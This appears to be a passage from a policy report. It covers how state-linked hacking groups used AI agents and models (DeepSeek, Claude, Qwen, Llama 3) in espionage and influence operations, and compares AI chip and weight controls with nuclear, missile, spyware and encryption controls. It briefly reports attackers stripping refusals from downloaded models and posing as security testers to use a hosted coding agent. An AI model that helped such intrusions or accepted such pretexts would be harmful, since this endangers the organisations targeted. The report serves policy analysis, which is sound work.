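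CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group went on working inside nine organisations after breaking in. The company told the trade publication CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. Nine is the safer number, though it is probably too low, because investigators can confirm an intrusion only where they can examine the victim's systems.

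The agents mainly let the group do more at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands achieve nothing, since the program works largely by trial and error. The methods were familiar. At a Greek government body, the agents used keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never replaced those keys.

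Greece has partly confirmed this account. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* reports that the head of the national cybersecurity authority blamed a known Chinese group for an attack on the foreign ministry. CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body, so this may be a different attack.

Other attackers have also used ARTEX. Microsoft attributes a break-in at the backup service of ConnectWise, a software company, to Storm-0940, another China-aligned group. The FBI says the break-in gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Attackers using ARTEX also took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, but iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China was probably responsible. TRT Haber's *Çin bağlantılı hackerların, yapay zeka kullanarak bazı ABD kurumlarına sızmış olabileceği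 iddiası* relays a *New York Times* story in which unnamed American officials link Chinese users of ARTEX to intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Neither agency has confirmed it.

### Downloaded weights or DeepSeek's own service

The public evidence is not enough to determine whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's published weights or the company's own service, where DeepSeek could have closed the group's accounts.

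Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, which covers a CrowdStrike briefing, suggests that the group may have saved money by running models on its own machines, though CrowdStrike does not seem to have observed this.

Some evidence suggests that attackers use hosted models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an FBI alert of 13 November that describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers. Amazon found other attackers stealing the keys to people's model accounts and using them to pay for further thefts. However, ARTEX could also run on downloaded models, because it works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, and common software for running downloaded weights offers that interface.

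Price also makes it somewhat more likely that the group used a hosted service. An intrusion of this size would have cost a few hundred dollars at most if the agents mostly reread cached text, so the group had little financial reason to buy machines. A group working for the Chinese state may also worry less than a foreign one about what DeepSeek can see. Another company could have hosted the published weights, in which case that company, not DeepSeek, could have cut the group off.

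Even if Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's service, closing its accounts would have achieved little. The group could have kept using the same model by running the downloaded weights itself or switching to another host.

Running the model would not have taken many chips. Two hundred operations in 11 days is about 18 a day. The FBI found that models from DeepSeek's Flash family dominate on attackers' ARTEX servers. If each operation used as much text as the intrusion CrowdStrike measured, V4.1-Flash would need about ten H100s, even without caching, by the previous section's rough estimates. The true number could be several times higher and still be a small fraction of the 758 H100s at which the American rental rule starts to apply.

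### Chinese groups in Taiwan

In August 2026, TeamT5 reported that several groups it believes work with the Chinese government had used DeepSeek at many stages of their operations, based on scripts and logs it had obtained. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code, and Teleboyi used it to map a company's presence on the internet. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, against a Taiwanese company's email system.

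According to NDTV, the groups value DeepSeek partly because they can customise it, which suggests that some of them run or retrain the weights themselves. They also use American models when they can. A group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company after posing as an engineer who was testing security.

TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to use AI, though political tension or better detection could also explain the increase. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker launched an autonomous campaign with DeepSeek but succeeded only after going back to working by hand.

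### Iran

Iranian hackers have mostly used hosted American models. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that members of one group had used to learn about industrial equipment and write code. In *Iranian are weaponizing ChatGPT and Gemini for cyberattacks on the US*, Gupta summarises a *Financial Times* report that Iranians have since used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to write malware, invent online identities and compose phishing messages in fluent Hebrew and Arabic. OpenAI says it disables accounts when it finds harmful activity.

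CyberAv3ngers, which OpenAI banned in 2024, belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, now says the group has added AI tools to its own servers, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) also reports evidence that Iranian hackers are using AI in attacks on critical infrastructure.

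The evidence does not establish that the group has moved to downloaded weights. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the servers run LiteLLM, a free program that gives access to many models, hosted or self-run, through one interface. Researchers also found possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, although nobody has shown that Claude was used in an attack. Because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, those servers would almost certainly be passing requests to a hosted copy, and the host could refuse them.

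The October 2026 attack on French refrigeration systems shows how quickly people can make claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. Overnight on 11–12 October, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food businesses. They spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros and caused at least 15 fires, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026). On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guards unit behind CyberAv3ngers. Iran called the accusation baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

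Three days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the Iranians had used a Chinese AI model. The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* quotes no evidence for this. According to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026), French intelligence agencies mentioned a Chinese-made tool, but it was for finding equipment connected to the internet. Bessent may have confused the two, or had intelligence that neither government has published. He was also about to discuss AI with Chinese officials, which gave him a reason to stress the dangers of Chinese models.

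AI could have helped. Claroty, an Israeli company that sells security for industrial systems, used it to reproduce, in 28 minutes, research on industrial refrigeration that had taken about six months. But reproducing known results is probably easier than finding them the first time, and the experiment does not show what the attackers did. Recorded Future has not independently tied CyberAv3ngers' servers to the French attack.

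### Russia and North Korea

Russian spies used Claude in the Midnight Blizzard operation, and Russia is also linked to two well-documented uses of open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that got some of its instructions from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

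The malware queried a copy of the model through Hugging Face, so the host could have cut off the malware's access. The model has 32 billion parameters and would fit on one H100, so APT28 could also have run it on its own server.

Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was using versions of Meta's Llama 3, run on its own servers and modified to remove their refusals, to write articles for fake news sites. The network had set up at least 200 new sites since March of that year. This is the clearest public case of a group linked to a recipient state running downloaded weights for a hostile purpose. The number of sites does not show how many people read the articles or believed them.

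The best-known North Korean case involves a hosted model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for the government despite sanctions. Many of their requests looked like ordinary office work, which makes such accounts hard to spot. CrowdStrike tracks North Korean operatives of this kind as Famous Chollima, and InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike sees AI innovation driving new wave of cyber espionage* reports that the group used AI in operations against technology firms.

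### Armed forces and ordinary government use

Public evidence on military use comes mainly from friendly states. The July 2025 Hindustan Times article *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* cites a report that the Israeli armed forces' use of GPT-4 rose 20-fold after the start of the war in Gaza. A British source says everyone in the British intelligence services has access to a language model cleared for top-secret material. The French company Mistral works with France's military AI agency.

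A provider can still withdraw a hosted service from a friendly army. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Withdrawal is harder when a model runs on secure servers cut off from the internet, as it typically does in intelligence agencies, because the developer cannot see the requests and has to rely on its contract.

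There is much less evidence about how hostile states' armed forces use spread models. CSIS found that Russia adapts published models for military use, but this finding gives little information about which units use them or how well they work.

Ordinary adoption is easier to document. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer with government funding, built its model on Qwen.

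Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. Its developers built earlier versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so Singapore has changed suppliers at least once.

None of this is misuse, and nobody has a reason to stop it. But it means restrictions on Chinese weights would affect American allies as well as hostile states. Japan and Singapore would then need another supplier for the next generation of their models.

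### Why the record is unreliable

Companies that host models can see misuse and publish reports about it. When a group runs a model on its own machines, outsiders usually learn of misuse only if the group is careless or an investigation succeeds. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of an operator's instructions, TeamT5 obtained logs, and other researchers found a hacking company's screenshots on a public shared drive. More careful groups are therefore missing from the public record.

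If analysts learned of half the operations that used hosted models but only one in twenty of those that ran models on private machines, hosted use would appear ten times as common even if the two were equally common. The small number of self-run cases in the public record is therefore weak evidence that such use is rare.

Security companies also gain from alarming findings. The National Law Review (2026) reproduces CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign, including a recommendation to install a product such as CrowdStrike's own. One recovered instruction was for the agents to look for computers without that product. This detail may be true, but it also helps advertise the product.

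Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Des pirates chinois ont-ils utilisé une IA américaine pour mener des attaques ?* says that many specialists doubted Anthropic's account of how much of the work in its GTG-1002 report Claude had done, partly because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others check.

Rohit Nambiar, who helped write Google's report on ARTEX, accepted that such programs work but described the activity in that report as a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. He had seen no evidence of hacking without human direction.

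The record also contains more evidence about China, a source state, than about recipient states. The cases of Vapor Panda, Storm-0940 and the groups in TeamT5's findings, all from China, show that published models are good enough for real espionage. They do not show that Iran or a smaller state could do the same, although the FBI says ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complex operations.

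### What would have stopped each case

The table gives the measure that seems most likely to have stopped or limited each case. These are judgements, because nobody can rerun an operation under a different rule.

| Case | Model and access | Measure most likely to have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, route unknown | Better defence |
| South Korean financial institutions | ARTEX, apparently by an individual in China | Police action in China |
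| Midnight Blizzard | Claude, hosted | Account bans, though only after the first thefts |
| APT28 malware | Qwen, hosted | Account bans, until the group ran the model itself |
| CopyCop | Llama 3, self-run | Withheld weights, until a substitute appeared |
| Iranian phishing and malware | ChatGPT and Gemini, hosted | Account bans |
| French refrigeration attack | No model shown | Better defence |
| North Korean job fraud | Claude, hosted | Account bans and action by the countries where the workers live |

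The table omits chip controls because none of these operations needed many chips. The hosted models ran on someone else's chips, and even Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two original Llama 3 models, fits on one H100 at 8 bits per parameter.

CopyCop is the only operation that withholding weights might have stopped, and probably not for long. When Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024, Mistral and Alibaba had already published models that could write a passable news article. To prevent a task this easy, a restriction would have had to cover several companies in at least three countries.

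Account bans work on the widest range of cases, but banned users tend to go elsewhere. OpenAI banned CyberAv3ngers in 2024, but two years later the group had software that could connect it to whichever models still accepted its requests.

Better defence would have helped in most of these cases, and it works regardless of which model the attacker uses. The Greek body could have replaced its old keys, and French shops could have taken their refrigeration controllers off the open internet.

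Government action against attackers on its own territory is most promising when they do not work for that government. Chinese police, for example, could look for whoever robbed the South Korean institutions. Many North Korean IT workers live in China and Russia. A 2017 United Nations resolution already required every member state to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but enforcement is lacking.

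When a government ordered the operation, its police will not help, and other states can only try to influence its decisions. France is seeking international arrest warrants for three Iranians over the refrigeration attack. The United States had already sanctioned two of them in 2024, and if the French attribution is right, the sanctions did not deter them.

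## Supply controls and negotiated restraint for earlier technologies

Governments have restricted who could buy nuclear equipment, missiles, hacking tools and encryption, and have bargained with the governments that wanted them. The nuclear record is the longest, and political scientists have tried to measure how much foreign supply contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Foreign help with nuclear weapons

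The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material. A state can *enrich* uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 to about 90 per cent, or *reprocess* used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied what happened when a more advanced nuclear state helped another with either process, gave it weapons-grade material or helped it design a weapon. He calls this sensitive assistance and excludes ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges from it.

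Twelve states received such help between 1958 and 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this help. In 1958 Israel had only an atomic-energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design, and Israel had its first weapon by 1967. Iraq, which received much less help, tried one enrichment method after another in the 1980s without success.

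Kroenig compared states' *hazard rates* for getting the weapon, the same kind of quantity as Commey's acquisition rate. With wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances held constant, the rate was 711 per cent higher, or about eight times as high, for states that had received sensitive help. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, it was 338 per cent higher for those that had received such help.

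Those figures rest on three countries. Given the standard error, the true multiple for the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28. The result holds when Kroenig drops any one of the three countries, but not when he drops two. Governments that badly want the bomb are also the most likely to ask for help, so some of the apparent effect may come from that desire rather than from the help. Kroenig compared recipients with similar states that received nothing and found an even larger effect, but his data do not measure how much each government wanted the bomb. Six of the nine new nuclear states built the bomb without sensitive help, and nine of the twelve states that received such help had no bomb by 2000.

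In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann (2008) argued that ordinary civil nuclear help also makes weapons programmes more likely. Using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements, he estimated that each additional one raised a state's rate of starting a weapons programme by 11 per cent and its rate of acquiring a weapon by 12 per cent. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its programme. Fuhrmann says this increase raised its rate of starting one by 88 per cent, though compounding 11 per cent eight times gives about 130 per cent. He argues that trained people and equipment accumulate until a weapon looks feasible and tempting. The published version, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), adds that the effect is strongest when the state also faces a security threat.

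Suppliers usually offer civil nuclear help to gain political cooperation, but the equipment may outlast the alliance. According to Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States gave Iran a research reactor, fuel and shielded "hot cells" while the two were allies. Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor for secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992.

Other scholars dispute the claim about civil help. Kroenig found that states that received help with an ordinary reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied directly to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that an energy programme gives a state more technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions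 more costly. Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium each signed more than 90 agreements and never built a weapon. There is stronger evidence that sensitive help is dangerous than that reactors are.

Kroenig's list of recipients also gives a rough test of supply control. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on limits. The eight states that first received help by 1980 got it mostly from France, the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany. The four that first received it afterwards (Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) got it from China or Pakistan, neither of which belonged to the group at the time. Members had largely stopped providing help, and states outside the group had taken over. Both of these suppliers had received help themselves, Pakistan from China and China from the Soviet Union.

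Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that governments act strategically, helping other states towards the bomb when this will constrain an enemy and refusing when it would threaten themselves. A supply control therefore lasts only as long as every capable supplier has a reason to keep it.

### What states wanted, and what others offered

Sagan wrote in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that a state may seek these weapons because it fears an enemy, because powerful groups at home want the programme, or because its leaders want the prestige. He thought policy should address these sources of demand instead of concentrating on guarding stockpiles and restricting technology.

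Fuhrmann's figures partly support him. Having a long-standing rival raised the rate of starting a weapons programme by 868 per cent, compared with 325 per cent for industrial capacity. But rivalry had no statistically significant effect on acquiring the weapon once Fuhrmann allowed for foreign help, while industrial capacity had a very large effect. Demand seems to have had more influence on which states started a programme, and supply on which states acquired the weapon.

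Fuhrmann lists 20 states that ran a nuclear weapons programme, half of which eventually got the bomb. The other ten include five that had received sensitive nuclear help: Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Taiwan. So a state could want the bomb, have some of the means to build it, and still stop or fail.

Security guarantees probably explain some of these cases. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for defence. In Fuhrmann's data, an alliance with a nuclear power had no clear effect on whether a state started a programme. It lowered the rate of acquiring a weapon by 86 per cent with one of his two sets of dates, but the effect was not significant with the other. Allies may have felt free to start a programme but been unable to finish it against their protector's wishes.

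**The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)**, in force since 1970, added a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return they may receive civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Fuhrmann notes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member.

That record makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because governments that wanted the bomb could stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Membership lowered the rate of starting a programme by about 90 per cent with one set of dates, but the effect was not significant with the other. Kroenig suggests that his odd result on reactors could mean the bargain works, since states may give up the weapons option in exchange for civil help. But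 Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) point to research by Brown and Kaplow on whether the IAEA's technical aid spreads the means to build a bomb.

All these percentages call for caution. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) re-examined the factors that such studies use and found that most explain past cases poorly and even fewer help predict new ones. The case histories and the direction of the effects are probably more reliable than the estimated sizes.

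Few states have given up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal before joining the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s. Ukraine did so partly in exchange for assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia, which Russia broke in 2014. Anyone who now offers a recipient state similar assurances has to explain why they would be kept when Ukraine's were not.

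### Missiles and armed drones

Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an understanding among suppliers, not a treaty. It now has 35 members. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they review exports of smaller systems and parts case by case.

The regime helped to stop some programmes. Argentina had been developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, but cancelled it in the early 1990s after suppliers cut off technology and the United States applied pressure. Argentina's new government also wanted better relations with Washington, which weakened its demand for the missile. Refusing to supply technology can also delay a capable state for many years. In 1993 Russia backed out of a promise to transfer the technology for a cryogenic rocket engine to India,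 which did not successfully fly its own until 2014, though such engines suit satellite launchers better than missiles.

The regime did not stop North Korea, which obtained Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt, copied them and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry studied the regime case by case and found that it slowed or ended several programmes but could not contain the most determined states.

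Armed drones are a clearer example of how another supplier can undercut a country's restraint. The United States sold its large armed drones to very few countries, but around 2011 China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, began selling similar ones. Its buyers included Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. A study by Horowitz and two colleagues, covering the period up to 2019, found that autocracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones after China entered the market.

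Turkey, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, failed to get armed drones from the United States and developed its own. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well below the regime's main threshold of 500 kilograms, and dozens of states have bought it. Iran's Shahed attack drones, which Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022, also fall well below that threshold. The American refusals delayed some buyers by several years but also gave new suppliers a market. In 2020 Washington relaxed its own policy on slower drones, partly to win back sales. Once drones had spread, air defences and jamming did more than any export rule to limit the damage.

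### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. China and Israel are not members. In December 2013 the group added controls related to intrusion software, which secretly gets past a device's defences to take its data or control it. The controls cover the systems that create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Members hoped this would catch companies that sell spyware to governments without treating every infected phone as an export.

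The wording was still too broad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to report flaws to foreign colleagues. Members added exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. Any control on AI hacking tools could have the same problem, because defenders also use these tools.

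European governments applied the controls sooner. In 2016 Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence, after leaked files had shown that it sold to repressive governments. The German company FinFisher closed in 2022 during a criminal investigation into whether it had exported spyware without a licence.

Neither case did much to shrink the trade. Israel copies the Wassenaar lists into its own law and requires spyware companies to get licences. Its government licensed NSO Group to sell Pegasus, a program that takes over phones, to many foreign governments. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from commercial companies between 2011 and 2023, including 56 that bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Israel could refuse licences but often approved them, which fits Kroenig's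 account of nuclear suppliers.

Measures against particular companies seem to have had more effect. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in 2021, which hurt the company's finances, and in 2025 an American court barred it from targeting WhatsApp users. Phone makers fixed the flaws that Pegasus used. These measures raised the price of spyware but did not end its sale, because other companies have continued to sell similar tools.

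### Encryption

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Companies could freely export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long, which intelligence agencies could break by trying every possible key. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

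By then, stronger encryption had already spread abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly reached other countries. The US government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. In 1999 a George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

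American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and courts began to consider whether computer code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of strong encryption to most private users abroad and required little more than a notice for published source code. The controls had delayed the spread of encryption in ordinary products, where buyers take whatever the manufacturer includes, but had not kept it from governments or criminal groups that wanted it.

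Export controls on encryption also did damage that outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed. After encryption spread, police and intelligence agencies relied more on breaking into devices, which helped to create the market for spyware.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the network that had sold Pakistani nuclear technology was exposed. It applies to all states, including those that have not signed the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state actors, such as terrorists or smugglers, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for anyone to try, and they must protect sensitive materials and control their borders and exports.

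About 185 of the 193 UN members have sent at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution, and North Korea is among the few that have never reported. The reports mainly list laws. The Council has extended the committee's work until 2032, but the committee cannot conduct inspections or impose penalties. It mainly matches states that need help with states that offer it. Poor states often have a law but no laboratory inspectors or trained customs officers to apply it.

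Nobody can show how many plots the resolution prevented, but its weakness is clearer in places where governments cannot enforce their laws. The armed group Islamic State made and used mustard gas in such territory in Syria and Iraq. The resolution also depends on an honest account of who is responsible, because a law against smugglers has little effect on a government that is itself the supplier. Pakistan blamed the nuclear sales on its scientist A. Q. Khan, while Kroenig considers them state policy.

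### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has several components, and each resembles a different earlier technology.

| Feature | Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Takes an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Takes a leading chip factory | Takes a download |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each listed item of equipment | One to three at many steps | Companies in several countries |
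| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of enriched uranium | No fixed amount | One copy |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, at declared sites | No |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | Several years | Unlimited, but better models overtake it |

Chips are the closest match to the nuclear case, which is why Belfield borrows from it. Specifically, they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because they produce what other governments fear. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a state still needs them to run a model it has downloaded, whereas it no longer needs centrifuges once it has enriched its uranium. Chips also wear out, so a friendly government that turns hostile will not have a useful stock for as long as Iran had its American reactor.

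The comparison with nuclear controls is much weaker for small quantities. The IAEA specifies how much plutonium must never go missing, but there is no equivalent amount for chips, because 20 can hold a strong model and thousands may be needed to use it widely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the technical improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Nuclear controls also benefited from how hard the technology was to use. Chinese technicians had to stay in Pakistan until the enrichment plant ran, but a downloaded model runs without its developer's help.

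Published model weights resemble encryption software in that both are files, both spread through free releases, and foreign suppliers filled the gap that American rules left. Withholding weights is slightly less hopeless than this comparison suggests, because a model from two years ago is far behind the best, while a good encryption program from the 1990s could still protect a message decades later. Publishing weights is also riskier, since a model can help its user attack someone else, while encryption mainly protects its user.

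Armed drones are the best indication of what happens when the source states disagree. The United States refused to sell them, but China did, and other states learned to make their own. Nuclear suppliers did better because Washington and Moscow, though enemies, both feared more nuclear powers and cooperated to limit exports. By Kroenig's reasoning, China would restrict only the AI abilities that could hurt China, and its draft export rules are consistent with that.

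The NPT bargain depended on a line between what states gave up and what they kept. Reactor fuel typically contains 2 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and a weapon needs about 90, so a government could promise to stay below a limit and inspectors could check it. Language models have no such limit, because a ministry can use the same weights to translate letters and to write phishing emails, and almost every government wants the first use. A recipient government could promise to refrain from particular uses, or to prosecute people who misuse models on its territory, as Resolution 1540 requires for weapons. Inspectors would find the first promise much harder to check than an enrichment limit.

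## Direct dealings with recipient governments

Source states already bargain with recipient governments over AI, but mostly over access to chips. The United States has gone furthest of these states, trading chips to Gulf governments for security promises, investment and military support. What a government wants in return strongly affects what it will promise and how anyone could check that promise.

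### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) have the same right for their Emirati data centres. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have it until 6 April 2027. Any other company needs a licence or a place on the approved list, which the Commerce Secretary grants case by case after reviewing the applicant's compliance record. No other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

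Washington approved the first chips for the UAE in November 2025 on condition that the country gave security assurances and set up a "Regulated Technology Environment", as Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports. The chips arrived in May 2026.

The wider access in July had more to do with the American war against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, the national-security adviser who controls G42, had bought 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency business belonging to the Trump family. Democrats call the purchase a conflict of interest, which the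 White House denies.

The US has several ways to oversee the chips. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. All end users of licence-free chips must be on the approved list. American companies run much of the new capacity, and the US government can give them orders directly.

It may soon be able to do the same with G42. Emirati officials have said the company plans to become American, with mostly American owners. If it doesn't do so by April, it must apply to keep its status. The rule does not define what becoming an American company means. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring the company. If G42 did become American, an agreement with a foreign government would become an ordinary control at the source.

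These terms mainly lower the risk that chips or computing power will leak to China or Iran. Earlier administrations had refused the UAE for fear of such leaks, and G42 has since cut its ties with Huawei. The terms do very little to limit how the UAE itself uses AI. The July rule sets no new limits on use by the UAE's armed forces or intelligence services, and it removed some earlier restrictions on missile-related uses. This matters because journalists reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, reporters and foreign leaders.

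Saudi Arabia started with the same allowance as the UAE in November 2025, when the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. By the measure that American export rules use, 35,000 of these chips equal about 120,000 H100s, four times the highest guess for Russia in an earlier section. But Saudi Arabia still has only a licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. Park suggests that defence ties explain part of the difference, as does the export control officer, since it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Huawei has also run a cloud service in the kingdom since 2023.

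The Saudi arrangement gives Washington more chances to ask for something in return. Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so its first approval covered about a tenth of that. In October it agreed with Nvidia on about 27,000 more. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would use most of the later deliveries, which still need final agreements. Neither government has to give back chips it already has, and those will work for several years, so the threat that matters to both is losing access to the next generation of chips.

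In November 2026 the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are not on the list.

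### Malaysia and other host states

A host state has to watch its ports and data-centre tenants. In return it gets easier chip licences and avoids the penalties governments may face under the November rule if they tolerate evasion. Malaysia has much to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply.

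His ministry could not yet check whether they did. He admitted to a Malaysian newspaper that it had no details of the operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never had to report them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some only rent out space and power to customers who bring their own machines, so they may not know who ultimately uses the chips. An analyst at MBSB Research, a Malaysian firm, proposed a confidential reporting system so that operators could identify affected sites without exposing their clients to competitors.

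Malaysia has had a Strategic Trade Act since 2010, and in July 2025 it added further requirements for the export, transit and transhipment of powerful American AI chips. On 12 November, Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported plans for a data-centre bill, which should reach Parliament in 2027, probably after the American deadline of 17 February. The planned disclosure rules cover only chips subject to American export controls, so a data centre full of Huawei chips would not have to declare them.

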